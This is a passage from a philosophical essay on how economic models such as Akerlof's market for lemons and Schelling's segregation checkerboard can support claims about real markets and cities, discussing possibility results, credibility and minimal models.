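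He supports it with a national survey of 2,809 families from 1956. Hospital insurance covered 63% of people aged 45 to 54 but only 31% of those over 65. Among men, average uninsured medical spending rose from $66 at ages 55 to 64 to $80 after 65, while insured spending fell from $105 to $70. Akerlof says only that these figures do not contradict his account, and they can show little more than that. He notes that most Americans with medical insurance had it through group policies, which generally went to people healthy enough to work. Some people would therefore have lost their coverage when they retired, regardless of what anyone knew about their health. Better evidence is a textbook's remark that insurers look more carefully at people who ask for a policy before an agent has approached them. This suggests that companies did fear attracting bad risks, though it doesn't show that this fear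 kept older people uninsured.

Akerlof's example of minority employment fits the model less well. He argues that an employer who only wants to maximize profit may refuse to hire members of a minority for responsible jobs, because the employer cannot tell which applicants are qualified and uses race to estimate their schooling and general ability. Good teaching in a slum school then mostly raises the reputation of the whole group, so the individual student gains little and has little reason to train unless employers look at something besides race.

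Employers, like used-car buyers, judge individuals by a group average. But in the car model, sellers of good cars know what they have and withdraw because the price is too low. Here the employer refuses to hire, and the applicants may not know their own ability either. Akerlof quotes the economist Theodore Schultz, who says that nobody can know what students are capable of until schools have found and cultivated it. To the extent that this is true, both sides are ignorant, and in Akerlof's own calculation equal ignorance does not stop trade. The employment case therefore needs an argument that the car model doesn't provide.

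Akerlof argues that the cost of dishonesty includes both what cheated customers lose and the honest business that never takes place because customers can't distinguish honest sellers from dishonest ones. In the model, this second loss is half a unit of utility per car, and the number of cars sold falls from *N* to zero. He uses the idea to give some structure to the common remark that business is difficult in poor countries, where he thinks quality varies more. His examples are from India, where about 85% of exports came under some form of quality control and housewives had to pick out stones that someone had deliberately mixed into the rice. These examples show that cheating was a problem and that people still bought rice despite it, but not how much trade it prevented.

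His last application is to credit. Large banks in Indian cities lent at 6% to 10%, while village moneylenders charged 15%, 25% and even 50%. Akerlof explains why outsiders don't close this gap by borrowing in the city and lending in the village at slightly less than the moneylender's rate. He argues that the moneylender knows his clients and a newcomer does not, so the newcomer attracts the borrowers whom the moneylender has turned away. A mill manager told him in 1968 that cotton-ginning companies in Iran, which borrowed from banks in Tehran and lent to growers, expected heavy losses from unpaid debts in their first years because they knew so little about local conditions.

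The Iranian case is the paper's best example of the process, since an uninformed lender enters a market and loses money. But Akerlof says that lenders need either personal knowledge of the borrower or an easy way to enforce the contract. A newcomer to a village probably lacks both, and we cannot tell from high interest rates which matters more. Akerlof is more careful about Indian industry, where families and religious or caste communities controlled most firms. Rich landlords may have kept their savings out of industry because they were afraid to trust firms run by other communities, but he says it is extraordinarily difficult to distinguish this explanation from a taste for consumption or low profits.

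Akerlof says that all these cases reflect the "Lemons Principle" but, as Sugden points out, never defines it. On Sugden's reading, the safest conclusion from the examples is that each market resembles the model in some way. The resemblance is close for insurance and for lending to strangers, but looser for employment, where the model's main feature, the withdrawal of good sellers who know they are good, may be absent.

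### Guarantees, brand names and graded eggs

In a short section on "counteracting institutions", Akerlof lists arrangements people have developed to deal with uncertain quality. A guarantee moves the risk from the buyer to the seller. A brand name lets customers retaliate against a disappointing product by no longer buying the brand. Licenses and diplomas certify the skills of doctors, barbers and other workers. Restaurant chains are his most detailed example. In the United States they are most often found on highways between cities, where few customers are local. A traveler can expect the chain's hamburger to be better than the average local one, while locals usually know a place they prefer.

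Such an arrangement can greatly increase sales. In Autor's version of the model, each painting is worth between $0 and $100,000 to its seller and 50% more to a buyer, but none sells without an appraisal. If sellers can get a free and trustworthy appraisal, those with the best paintings will do so first. Buyers then expect less of the paintings without an appraisal, which gives the sellers of the next-best paintings a reason to get one, and so on down to the worst painting. If an appraisal costs $5,000, it is worthwhile only for paintings worth at least $10,000 to their sellers, but nine out of ten paintings can still sell.

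Three journals rejected Akerlof's paper before the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* accepted it. According to his 2003 essay, the *American Economic Review* and the *Review of Economic Studies* both told him that they did not publish papers on such trivial subjects. In two detailed reports, referees for the *Journal of Political Economy* argued that he was wrong, since eggs and other farm products of different grades were sorted and sold. If the paper was right, they said, no goods could be traded and economics would be different. Such rejections are common even for work that becomes famous. Gans and Shepherd (1994), in *How Are the Mighty Fallen*, collected more than sixty essays from leading economists and found that most had had papers rejected, many of them frequently.

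Akerlof replies in the essay that the claim about no goods being traded exaggerates what he wrote, and the calculations above support him. The objection about eggs is more interesting. The referees took sorted eggs as evidence against the theory because the egg market works. Akerlof could answer that people sort eggs because the market would work badly if they didn't, and he makes the same argument about guarantees and brand names in his section on institutions. Sugden objected to this argument because it counts a misfit with the model as support for it.

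Autor suggests that the institutions could be evidence, because if sellers' private knowledge is a serious problem, somebody should be trying to solve it. A complete absence of remedies would therefore be a reason to doubt that the problem exists. This test is fair in principle but easy to pass, because guarantees and brand names have other uses. A guarantee also insures a buyer against defects that the seller doesn't know about, and a traveler may choose a familiar restaurant just to avoid thinking about where to eat.

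Sugden tries to state a hypothesis that Akerlof could be proposing: if sellers know more than buyers and there are no counteracting institutions, the average quality of the goods traded is lower than the average quality of all such goods. An economist could check this, at least roughly. But the hypothesis is false even for some markets built like Akerlof's. If quality runs from 1 to 2, every car is sold, so the average car sold is exactly as good as the average car, even though owners know everything about their cars and there are no guarantees. To predict whether good cars will leave a particular market, an economist would need to know how widely their quality varies and how much more buyers value them than owners do. Akerlof gives neither figure for any of the markets he discusses.

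## What a possibility result can refute or add

Schelling showed that a rule about neighbors can segregate the pieces on a board, and many readers took him to have shown that mild preferences could produce segregation in a city. "Could" here may mean either that nothing we know rules this out or that it can actually happen.

### Two meanings of "could"

Something is epistemically possible if nothing we know about the actual world rules it out. It is objectively possible if it could be the case, or could have been, regardless of what anyone knows. Suppose a woman who has lost her keys says they could be in the car. This is a claim about epistemic possibility, and it is no longer true once she has searched the car and found nothing. The search does not refute the claim that she could have left them there, which is about objective possibility.

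On the epistemic reading, Schelling's claim is that, given our evidence, mild preferences may have divided a particular city, such as Chicago. A historian could make this false by showing that something else accounts for the whole division. On the objective reading, the claim is that mild preferences can divide a city of a certain kind. The historian's discovery would not count against this, because mild preferences might have divided Chicago if the actual cause had been absent. Evidence that people with mild preferences almost never move because of their neighbors would count against it.

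Verreault-Julien (2018), in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, treats a model as evidence for a claim of possible explanation. To judge how good the evidence is, we need to know which claim it is for. Objective possibility also varies with the facts we hold fixed:

| What we hold fixed | What it takes for mild preferences to be able to produce segregation |
|---|---|
| Logic and mathematics | The rules are consistent and lead to a segregated board |
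| Human psychology as well | People can have such preferences and will move because of them |
| The housing market of an American city as well | Those people can find and afford homes where they would be content |

Anyone who runs a simulation of Schelling's model can confirm that it is logically possible for mild preferences about neighbors to produce segregation, but this is of little use on its own. It is also logically possible that giant magnets under the streets pull black and white families apart, and that gives a city official no reason to change housing policy.

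The checkerboard is more informative than the magnets because its result is not obvious from its rules. But the result only shows what happens if residents follow certain rules on a certain kind of board. To conclude that mild preferences could divide an American city, we also need reasons to think that Americans could behave in roughly that way and that conditions in their cities would allow it.

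### Grüne-Yanoff's argument

Till Grüne-Yanoff (2012), in *Appraising Non-Representational Models*, defends the checkerboard as a source of knowledge about the world, though he doesn't think it represents any actual city. In his view, people learn from a model when it justifies a change in their confidence in some hypothesis about the world. Unlike an ideal reasoner, who would not need models, people miss many of the conclusions that follow from their beliefs, and a model can help them draw these conclusions.

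Applied to Schelling, the argument has three premises:

1. People were confident that segregation requires either strong prejudice or a policy of keeping groups apart.
2. The checkerboard presents a relevant possibility in which segregation arises without either.
3. If segregation can arise without either, then it doesn't require one of them.

These people should therefore become less confident. Grüne-Yanoff mentions only racist preferences. The premise also includes policy, which comes from Hausman's reading of Schelling. This makes the premise more plausible, because a law can separate people who have no prejudice.

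The third premise is a matter of logic. The claim that segregation requires strong prejudice or policy and the claim that it can arise without them cannot both be true, so a person's confidence in the two cannot consistently add up to more than 100%. Someone who is 80% sure that the checkerboard shows a real possibility can be at most 20% sure that segregation requires strong prejudice or policy. This holds only if "can" and "requires" refer to the same kind of possibility. If the old belief was about American cities with their actual housing markets, and the checkerboard shows only that certain rules are consistent, the belief and the result do not conflict.

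### Did anyone hold the belief?

Grüne-Yanoff writes that until Schelling's model appeared, people widely believed that racist preferences were a necessary cause of segregation. He names nobody who believed this in his discussion of the checkerboard. Taken literally, the belief was already untenable for anyone who knew that economic sorting can partly separate whites from blacks even if nobody cares about color.

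People more plausibly held a narrower belief, that when color-conscious choices divide a city, the people making them must want it divided. Schelling's warning against inferring motives from maps suggests he thought his readers were prone to this mistake. Earlier work on tipping hadn't corrected it. Grodzins's limit of 20% black residents describes whites who insist on a large majority, whereas Schelling's residents can be satisfied with half.

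Many people probably held a looser belief, that a sharply divided city is good evidence of strong prejudice or organized exclusion. The checkerboard does not refute this. Even if mild preferences can divide a city, prejudice or exclusion might still have divided 95 of every 100 segregated cities. To weaken the looser belief by much, Schelling would have needed to show that mild preferences often divide cities, and he has only examples such as the cafeteria to suggest that they do. His result is therefore strongest against a strict belief that perhaps few people held. It also affects people who had never considered mild preferences as a cause, since they had in effect given that explanation no chance and now have to give it some.

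The value of such a refutation also depends on whether the belief mattered. Another of Grüne-Yanoff's examples is Sugarscape, a set of computer models by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell. In one of them, agents start in a block at the southwest corner of a grid and move toward the sugar they can see, which grows back slowly after they eat it. They migrate northeast in waves, although no single agent can move in that direction. Epstein and Axtell had not expected this. Grüne-Yanoff concludes that anyone who was confident that the search for food could not cause such waves has learned something. That is right by his definition, but few people can have had an opinion on the matter, and no policy depended on it. The belief about segregation mattered more because it affected whom people blamed and what they thought a government could do.

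### Does the checkerboard reach the right possibility?

The second premise requires residents who aren't strongly prejudiced. Grüne-Yanoff describes the version in which a resident moves if more than half of his neighbors are of the other kind, and he calls this wish to avoid being in the minority non-racist. Schelling would have called the resulting moves discriminatory. The wording matters because if any preference about the color of one's neighbors counts as racist, every resident is racist and the checkerboard is no counterexample. The model still shows that segregation can arise among residents who would all be content in an evenly mixed neighborhood.

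The possibility also has to be relevant. Grüne-Yanoff accepts a model's result as a relevant possibility if its starting conditions and process are at least possible, plausible or credible enough. He sorts models by whether their starting conditions and process are each actual or merely possible, and by whether their result is abstract or concrete. In this scheme, the checkerboard model has an abstract result and a merely possible process, but one of its starting conditions is actual because real people dislike being in the minority, as Schelling's everyday examples suggest.

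This differs from Grüne-Yanoff's earlier defense of the model. Casini (2014), in *Not-so-minimal Models*, quotes a 2009 paper in which Grüne-Yanoff said that Schelling "makes no effort to justify" labels such as "neighbor" and "preference" by pointing to real situations. The later version is fairer to Schelling and makes a stronger argument, because evidence that people have the preference supports a claim about what is psychologically possible, not just logically possible. But people who change tables in a cafeteria to avoid being outnumbered may not be willing to sell a house for the same reason, and the examples give little idea of how much expense and trouble people will accept.

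### Fumagalli's objection

Grüne-Yanoff (2009) called the checkerboard a minimal model, meaning that it does not resemble the world, obey natural laws or isolate any real factor the way an experiment separates one cause from the others. In *No Learning from Minimal Models* (2015), the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli argues that nobody can learn about the world from such a model, and complains that defenders of minimal models never explain which features enable people to learn from them. If the coins are in no way like people, it is unclear why their movements should change anyone's mind about people. One can add information about the real city, but then whatever one learns no longer comes from the model alone.

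The obvious reply is that the checkerboard does resemble a city in some ways. Fumagalli anticipates this in *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models* (2016). He distinguishes a narrow sense of "minimal", in which a model has no likeness to its target, from a broad sense, in which it may have some likeness that nobody has established. He uses the narrow sense because he thinks the broad one would make the question trivial. He grants that perhaps no scientific model is minimal in the narrow sense, since almost any two things are similar in some way. In that case, he says, the thesis that people can learn from minimal models would be empty.

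Casini agrees that hardly any economic model is literally minimal, and says the checkerboard model is not. Schelling interprets the coins as people, and the model is at least weakly similar to its target. But Casini goes further than Grüne-Yanoff, arguing that such models can sometimes support claims about what actually happens.

His evidence comes from two computer models of financial markets. Real prices have calm and turbulent periods, and large changes tend to follow large changes. A standard explanation is that prices simply reflect news from outside the market. In the model by Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi, some traders buy when the price is below an asset's underlying value and sell when it is above, while others follow the trend and the mood of the crowd. Traders switch between these groups according to which is more profitable. The underlying value changes at random, without calm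 or turbulent periods, but prices still become turbulent when the share of trend-followers passes a critical level. In the other model, by W. Brian Arthur, Blake LeBaron and colleagues, traders keep replacing their worst forecasting rules, and turbulence appears if they do so quickly enough.

Casini thinks these models show that turbulence doesn't require outside shocks, a refutation of the same form as Schelling's. He also thinks they explain actual turbulence, because traders in real markets differ from one another as they do in the models. In support, he says that the assumptions about traders are plausible and that the results hold when the modelers change the details.

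The refutation is more convincing than the explanation. Turbulence comes from traders switching between groups in one model and from traders revising their forecasting rules in the other, so reproducing the pattern does not show which process operates in a real market. Casini can answer that both models depend on differences among traders. But news could itself arrive in calm and turbulent periods, and then prices would show the same pattern for the standard reason. Ruling this out would require comparing actual prices with actual news.

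Fumagalli replies that Casini uses "minimal" less strictly than he does, so Casini's examples don't count against his thesis. He is right, but his objection then has little bearing on Schelling. Fumagalli concluded in 2015 that we learn nothing about real targets from minimal models unless we supplement them with information or presuppositions about those targets. Readers of Schelling have such information, since they know that people care who their neighbors are, can see who lives next door and sometimes move. Grüne-Yanoff's later account, in which a model helps us reason from our existing beliefs, already assumes such knowledge.

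The argument continued after the two papers. Fumagalli's conference abstract, *Minimal Models, Minimal Results*, describes a 2022 attempt by Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff to dissolve the disagreement by distinguishing epistemic from objective possibility. They argued that minimal models can justify claims about what is objectively possible for real targets. Fumagalli denies that such models can do this by themselves, but allows that other highly idealized models may give valuable knowledge of possibilities. He recommends giving up the strictest definitions of a minimal model, which seems sensible if Schelling's coins don't meet them.

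Fumagalli's criticism identifies a real gap, because a defender of Schelling has to say which likenesses matter. Sjölin Wirling, in *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*, proposes that modelers build and study relevantly similar counterparts of real systems. We reason similarly when we conclude that an unbroken cup can break because we have seen cups like it break. We know that a cup's material matters and its color doesn't, but it is much less clear whether a board without prices, landlords or moving costs is similar to a city in the relevant ways. Sugden tries to avoid having to list the relevant likenesses by relying on the credibility of the model world as a whole.

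### What Akerlof refuted

A parallel argument for Akerlof needs a belief that his model contradicts. One candidate is that goods will be traded whenever buyers value them more than their owners do. The used-car market in his main example is an exception, and one consistent exception refutes a claim about all markets, even if no actual market resembles it. Akerlof therefore needed less evidence about the world than Schelling did.

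But a careful economist would have claimed only that trade is efficient under certain assumptions, including one about what buyers and sellers know. Akerlof's example leaves that claim true. Some economists seem to have held something closer to the general claim, judging by the protests of referees at the *Journal of Political Economy*. Those protests are better evidence of a prior belief than any Grüne-Yanoff offers for segregation.

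A possibility result can also refute a more practical belief, that some premium is always high enough to cover an insurer's costs. Suppose people's expected medical costs are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000 a year, and each person will pay up to their own expected cost for a policy. At a premium of $1,000, only people with expected costs of at least $1,000 will buy, and their average cost is $1,500. If the insurer raises the premium to $1,500, the average rises to $1,750. The insurer loses money at every premium below $2,000, and at $2,000 almost nobody buys. An official who assumed that a private market can always cover everyone willing to pay their own expected cost would have to give up that assumption.

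However, people usually buy insurance because they dislike risk, and they will pay more than their expected cost. If everyone in the example would pay 50% more, the insurer can break even at a premium of $1,500. The buyers are then the people with expected costs of at least $1,000, who cost $1,500 on average, and half the population is insured. These figures are invented, like those in Akerlof's car example. The official has learned that the market can fail completely, but she would need to know how much people will pay to avoid risk before she could say whether it will.

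Akerlof's sketch of new and used cars resembles Schelling's case more closely. Like Schelling's mild preferences, the situation it describes is easy to believe of real people, since most drivers know more about their own car than a stranger does. The sketch refutes the claim that the joy of owning a new car is the only possible explanation for the low price of nearly new cars. People who thought it was just the most likely explanation can still think so, but they now have a rival explanation to consider.

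### A longer menu

A possible cause can be useful even if nobody had thought it impossible. Ylikoski and Aydinonat (2014), in *Understanding with theoretical models*, use the checkerboard to argue that a theoretical model makes better sense as part of a "menu of possible explanations", a set of candidate causes for an investigator to compare. Similarly, a mechanic with a car that won't start looks for signs of each fault that could stop an engine. Aydinonat (2018), in *The Diversity of Models as a Means to Better Explanations in Economics*, takes this comparison from the economist Dani Rodrik, who recommends starting with a set of models of engine failure instead of a full-size replica of a working engine.

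Ylikoski and Aydinonat distinguish causal scenarios from causal mechanism schemes. A causal scenario is a possible explanation of a particular fact, such as the segregation of one city between 1950 and 1970, and it includes particular people and events. A causal mechanism scheme is a general pattern that investigators can use to build scenarios for many cases. The checkerboard supplies a scheme in which people leave when too few of their neighbors are like them, and each departure makes others more likely to leave. To turn this into a scenario for a city, an investigator has to say who moved, where the vacant houses were and how small a minority people were willing to be in.

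If records show that hardly anyone in the city moved in response to new neighbors, the scenario is false there and no longer epistemically possible. But the scheme may still describe something objectively possible, and it could be the right basis for a scenario in another city.

A how-possibly model can also improve the explanation of a city's segregation when the process it describes did not occur there. Suppose an investigator considers only two explanations, organized exclusion and differences in income. She calculates that sorting by income alone would have left the city much more mixed than it is. She therefore rules out income as the main cause and concludes that it must have been exclusion, although she has no direct evidence of it.

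If she then reads Schelling, she has a third candidate, a chain of individual moves, and her argument by elimination no longer works. She now needs evidence that distinguishes a chain of moves from exclusion. If a chain of moves caused the division, the sales records should show black families buying houses in white areas and white families leaving soon afterward. If exclusion caused it, she should find refused sales and loans and very few such purchases. Suppose she finds many refusals and almost no purchases, and judges these records nine times as likely under exclusion as under a chain of moves. If she had thought the two explanations equally likely, she should now be 90% confident that exclusion was the main cause.

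Before she read Schelling, the researcher was practically certain that exclusion had caused the segregation, but she had not considered all the possible explanations. She is now slightly less confident, but her explanation is better because she has direct evidence of exclusion and can say why she prefers it to an alternative that would have produced a similar pattern of segregation.

The rejected candidate also helps her predict what will happen if the city ends the exclusion. If the residents dislike being outnumbered, a chain of moves might keep the city divided even after lenders and agents stop refusing black buyers. These preferences did not cause the original division, because exclusion had already kept the groups apart. An official who knew only what caused that division might therefore expect too much from a ban on discrimination. This is a clear example of Ylikoski and Aydinonat's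 claim that a scheme can improve our understanding of a phenomenon even when it doesn't describe the actual cause.

So far the investigator has treated the candidates as rivals, assuming that only one is the cause. Aydinonat points out that social facts often have several causes at once, and that economists often use more than one model in a single explanation. His example is Harold Hotelling's model of two sellers on a street with customers spread evenly along it. If prices are fixed, both sellers move to the middle, which economists use to explain why competing products are often so similar. If the sellers can also compete on price, this result disappears. Real firms face pressure both to resemble their competitors and to differ from them, so explaining how much products differ in one market may require models of both pressures and details about that market.

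Segregation could easily be a case of this kind, since Schelling doubted that anyone could separate its causes cleanly. If so, it may make little sense to ask which candidate explanation is true. The investigator would need to find out how much each cause contributed and whether it would have had any effect without the others.

A longer list of possible explanations has its own risk, because people may mistake a famous explanation for a likely one. Anyone can try Schelling's model with a handful of coins, while finding out how a city's banks treated black borrowers takes months in an archive, but the model's ease of demonstration is not evidence about the city. Someone who learns of the model has a reason to check whether families moved when their neighbors changed, and should wait for the answer before deciding how much of the segregation to attribute to mild preferences.

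## Credibility as a reason to trust a model

A longer list of possible causes helps a city official decide what to check, but gives her no reason to expect that any particular cause is at work. Sugden thought a good model could provide such a reason. In *Credible Worlds*, he argues that people can reason from Schelling's board to Philadelphia much as they reason from one real city to another, and that they can do so more confidently when it is easier to imagine that the model world is real.

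Sugden needs the credibility argument because deduction only shows what happens on the checkerboard at a certain threshold when everything else is as Schelling set it. Sugden points out that it is a theorem, not an empirical claim, that cities would become segregated if people lived on a checkerboard, came in just two colors, were content with one-third like neighbors, and so on. He thinks Schelling wanted readers to consider something much broader that doesn't follow from the theorem, namely that strong segregation will develop in any multi-ethnic city where people prefer not to live among a vast majority of another group.

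### From the board to the city

Sugden sets out three patterns of reasoning that could connect a model to the real world. He states them in general terms, and the table shows how each applies to Schelling's checkerboard. In all three, the first premise is that mild preferences cause segregation on the board.

| Pattern | What we know about real cities | What we then have reason to believe |
|---|---|---|
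| Explanation | People have mild preferences, and cities are segregated | Mild preferences cause the segregation |
| Prediction | People have mild preferences | Cities are segregated |
| Abduction (reasoning from an effect to its cause) | Cities are segregated | People have mild preferences |

The inductive step comes between the second and third columns. Sugden calls any reasoning from specific to more general claims inductive. Here the specific claim is that mild preferences cause segregation on a board, and the general one is that they tend to cause it wherever people have them. Someone who accepts the general claim has some reason to accept all three conclusions.

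An explanation of this kind can go wrong if residents have the preferences and the city is segregated, but lenders divided it by refusing black buyers. A prediction can fail because discontented residents can't afford to move. Abduction can fail because a city may be segregated even if its residents don't care who lives next door. Abduction is also the hardest of the three to attribute to Schelling, who warned against inferring people's motives from aggregate patterns.

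Abduction may achieve little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an investigator is 50% confident that the residents of a city have mild preferences. She thinks that 90% of cities with such residents are segregated, but so are 80% of other cities, because of exclusion and differences in income. Learning that this city is segregated should raise her confidence only to about 53%. If just 10% of the other cities were segregated, it would rise to 90%. She might use the checkerboard to help estimate how often mild preferences lead to segregation, but she can't use it to estimate how common segregation is without them, because Schelling left out every other cause.

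Sugden considers several ways to justify the inductive step. John Stuart Mill held that social causes combine like forces in physics, each making its own contribution whatever the others do. If so, a cause that works in a model should make the same contribution in a real city. Mill argued that a society has no properties except those that come from the individuals in it. Sugden replies that this, even if true, doesn't imply that causes add up. He puts more trust in robustness, but changing a model's assumptions only produces another model. He therefore relies on credibility to justify the remaining step from models to the real world.

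### Cleveland, Norwich and Ipswich

Someone who has found segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia, New York, Detroit, Toledo, Buffalo and Pittsburgh will expect to find it in Cleveland too, because the same forces are probably at work in its housing market. Sugden calls the seven cities natural models and asks why an invented city, such as Schelling's checkerboard, couldn't support the same inference, since Cleveland's geography may be no more like Baltimore's than like the checkerboard's.

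Baltimore and Cleveland share a federal housing policy and much of their history, so whatever divided one of them has probably affected the other as well. Someone can therefore reason from Baltimore to Cleveland without knowing the cause. Schelling's checkerboard contains only the cause he put there. To reason from it to Cleveland, one must already have some grounds for thinking that people in Cleveland care about their neighbors' color and move because of it.

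Sugden argues that to trust a model, we must be able to see it as one member of a category that also has real members. We can regard Schelling's boards as possible cities alongside New York, and Akerlof's market as a possible market alongside the actual ones for used cars or insurance. To do this, we must accept that the model world could be real, given what we know, or think we know, about the general laws governing events. Sugden calls the model a "parallel reality" that its author has constructed, rather than a simplified copy of our world. For example, nobody could arrive at a checkerboard by removing details from a real city such as Norwich.

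Sugden compares this kind of credibility to that of a realistic novel. Readers know the characters are invented and don't ask for evidence that the events took place, but they expect the events to follow from how the characters think and how the world works. They see it as a failure when someone acts out of character or a historical novel contains an anachronism. A novel can also teach readers what might happen to them. As a teenager, he read Stan Barstow's *A Kind of Loving*, in which an ordinary young man gets his girlfriend pregnant and ends up in a marriage he doesn't want. The book gave him a vivid sense of where some of his own possible actions could lead.

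Sugden admits he can't fully define credibility in economic models, but he offers two tests. One is that the assumptions should fit together naturally, not just avoid contradicting each other. A modeler may assume that people are highly rational or that they follow rough rules of thumb. But if he makes the same people brilliant in one situation and simple-minded in another for no clear reason, readers will suspect he chose the assumptions to get the result he wanted.

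This test excludes much economic theory. Itzhak Gilboa and three other economists described a practice in which theorists take an observed fact that seems not to fit standard theory and look for extra assumptions, however unrealistic, that let the theory explain it. They thought the reasoning behind this practice was similar to Sugden's account of credible worlds. In *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling*, Sugden (2023) disagrees and says such exercises have little or no scientific value. He had already remarked in 2000 that the lunch-table explanation of used-car prices sounds like a way to rescue conventional price theory.

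Sugden's other test is that the assumptions should fit what we know about real-world causes. He thinks both models pass. Studies of natural and laboratory markets support Akerlof's assumption that prices move toward the level at which supply equals demand. Psychological and sociological evidence and common experience support Schelling's assumption that many people have at least mildly segregationist preferences. The details don't have to match any actual case. A novelist whose plot requires a middle-aged Englishman can call him Frank, make him 48 and have him live in Ipswich. Sugden treats Akerlof's assumption that cars are worth exactly 50% more to buyers than to their owners the same way, as an arbitrary but sufficiently representative detail.

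But Akerlof's result depends on how much more buyers value the cars than sellers do, whereas the plot would be the same if Frank were 51. A reader who finds a 50% difference believable still can't tell whether the collapse is typical of such markets or comes from that choice of number.

Sugden also infers too much from the checkerboard. He says it gives us some reason to think that preferences for segregation cause the segregation of real cities, and that the amount of segregation doesn't depend on how strong those preferences are. Schelling's 1971 results don't support the second claim even for the checkerboard, because segregation rose steeply with the threshold. A reader can therefore find an imaginary city credible and still be mistaken about what happens there.

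In 2009, Sugden wrote that he regretted calling Akerlof's and Schelling's modeling strategies clearly realist, meaning that the two men were trying to describe causes in the real world. He also accepted that many modelers see their own work as conceptual exploration. He still thought that the idea of credible worlds captured something important about how scientists use models. This is a reasonable position, because a reader may be entitled to draw a conclusion from a model that its maker didn't intend.

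A more serious difficulty, present from the start, is that all inductive reasoning depends on judging two things to be similar in the ways that matter. Sugden agrees with David Hume that such judgments rest on associations the human mind finds natural. He thinks psychologists may be able to explain these associations, but that it may be impossible to show they are rational. If so, a model's credibility is evidence about the people who find it credible, and we need a further reason to treat it as evidence about cities.

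### Credible stories about impossible things

Sjölin Wirling argues that defenders of credibility haven't shown that a model's credibility is a reason to trust it. She sets aside Sugden's claims about actual cities and considers only the weaker thesis that a model's credibility is evidence that its result is possible. If credibility isn't evidence even of that, it can hardly be evidence of what caused segregation in Philadelphia.

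Her argument starts from a familiar problem about imagination. Some philosophers hold that being able to imagine a situation is a reason to think it possible. But it seems that people can imagine silver with an atomic number other than 47, which is impossible. A defender of imagination therefore has to say what prevents people from imagining impossible things, or from judging them possible once they have imagined them. Philosophers call this the problem of epistemic friction. Sjölin Wirling argues that credibility has the same problem:

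1. Sugden and Grüne-Yanoff explain the credibility of models by comparing them with fiction. On Grüne-Yanoff's more detailed version, a fictional world is credible if it is coherent and its events are plausible given its characters and circumstances.
2. Impossible stories can meet this standard. In Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*, the police use people who can foresee crimes to arrest the culprits in advance. An early twentieth-century science-fiction story is about a huge generator that disturbs the ether, a medium that physicists once believed in. A reader who didn't know that physicists had abandoned the ether would have no reason to find the story incredible.
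3. If models are credible in the same sense as stories, a credible model can also describe something impossible.
4. Defenders of credibility must therefore say under what circumstances it is evidence of possibility.

She considers two replies. A defender could say that models are credible in a special sense, which no impossible model satisfies. But this reply gives up the comparison with novels, which was supposed to explain what credibility is and why ordinary people can recognize it. Alternatively, the defender could require the person judging the model to have the right background knowledge. This deals with the ether story, but the defender must then say what the right knowledge is and how people acquire it.

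The laws of nature are an obvious candidate, and Sugden's phrase about general laws suggests them. But they are too weak for Schelling's purpose, because nobody doubted that tolerant people could form a segregated city without breaking a law of physics. Sjölin Wirling compares this with faster-than-light travel. Even if such travel is possible in the broadest sense, that doesn't refute the claim that the actual laws of physics rule it out.

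Someone judging whether Schelling's checkerboard model is credible can't rely on a confirmed theory of segregation, because the model is autonomous, meaning that it isn't derived from such a theory. Sociology has few laws to use instead, and those have exceptions. Sjölin Wirling concludes that defenders of credibility first have to say what kind of possibility they mean, since different kinds require different knowledge.

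Her challenge is most damaging to the view that a model is credible if it is coherent. Sugden requires more than coherence, and his second test would rule out police officers who employ clairvoyants. But he covers the evidence for Schelling's assumption in a single sentence and doesn't say how much evidence is enough.

If the claim is about American cities, an investigator can look for evidence of people's preferences and their ability to act on them, even without a theory of segregation. Surveys and sales records could supply much of it. Once she has that evidence, it already supports the claim, and the fact that the model seems credible adds nothing. Without it, her sense that the model is credible is at best a rough summary of what she happens to know about people and cities.

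### Whose experience counts

What people know about segregation depends partly on their experiences. Marino, in *Credibility is in the Eye of the Beholder*, takes this point from feminist philosophers, who have long argued that differences in social position affect what people know. She notes that Sugden himself acknowledged in 2013 that different people find different models credible. She argues that people with different beliefs and experiences about the causes of segregation will also disagree about whether Schelling's model is credible in a given context.

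A black woman whom several banks have refused a mortgage and a white economist who has moved three times without difficulty could disagree about whether Schelling's model is credible. In the model, anyone who dislikes his neighbors moves to the nearest suitable vacancy. The economist may find this natural, since nobody has ever prevented him from moving. To the woman, it leaves out what decided where she lives. She would find it as implausible as a novel about her city in which banks never refused mortgages to people like her.

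Credibility still has some value as evidence despite their disagreement, because each may know something that the other doesn't. She knows what lenders do, and he may have heard his white neighbors explain why they were leaving. But their disagreement does affect how much weight to give to agreement. If twenty economists have all moved freely from one pleasant suburb to another, their agreement that the model is credible is little better evidence than one economist's opinion. Marino warns of this danger in communities whose members are too much alike. The same caution applies to Sugden's evidence from common experience.

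Marino also argues that credibility is harder to rely on when a phenomenon has many complex causes, and that new how-possibly explanations can help produce ignorance. This qualifies the case for a longer list of possible explanations. An official who would rather not investigate her city's banks could cite Schelling and say that segregation doesn't require discrimination. That is true in the sense Schelling meant, but it has no bearing on whether those banks discriminated. It may still be enough to put off an inquiry, especially if the people who decide whether to hold one already find the model convincing.

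### Isolation and capacities

Other philosophers put less weight on whether we can believe in the model world as a whole. Mäki (2009), in *MISSing the World. Models as Isolations and Credible Surrogate Systems*, says that Schelling's assumptions isolate one mechanism by excluding collective action, zoning and large differences in income or price, as a chemist removes impurities from a sample. One can read Akerlof's omission of guarantees in the same way. Mäki sees no real conflict with Sugden, but he distinguishes conceivability from plausibility. The checkerboard mechanism is conceivable because it could exist given our general beliefs about people and society. It is plausible for a particular city only if we think it is likely to be at work there. Mäki requires evidence about specific cases for this, which Schelling did not provide. Nancy Cartwright looks for capacities, which are stable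 powers that a cause carries from one setting to another. On this approach, Schelling's model can teach us about real cases only if mild preferences have a stable power to separate people, and Akerlof's only if sellers' private knowledge has a stable power to keep good cars off the market. Sugden describes her as uncompromising in rejecting inductive arguments that she considers ungrounded.

Mäki's distinction between what is conceivable and what is likely usefully corrects Sugden, who uses "credible" for both. Ordinary knowledge of people may make Schelling's mechanism conceivable in Chicago, but it is not enough to make it likely that the mechanism divided the city.

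### Can the checkerboard explain an actual city?

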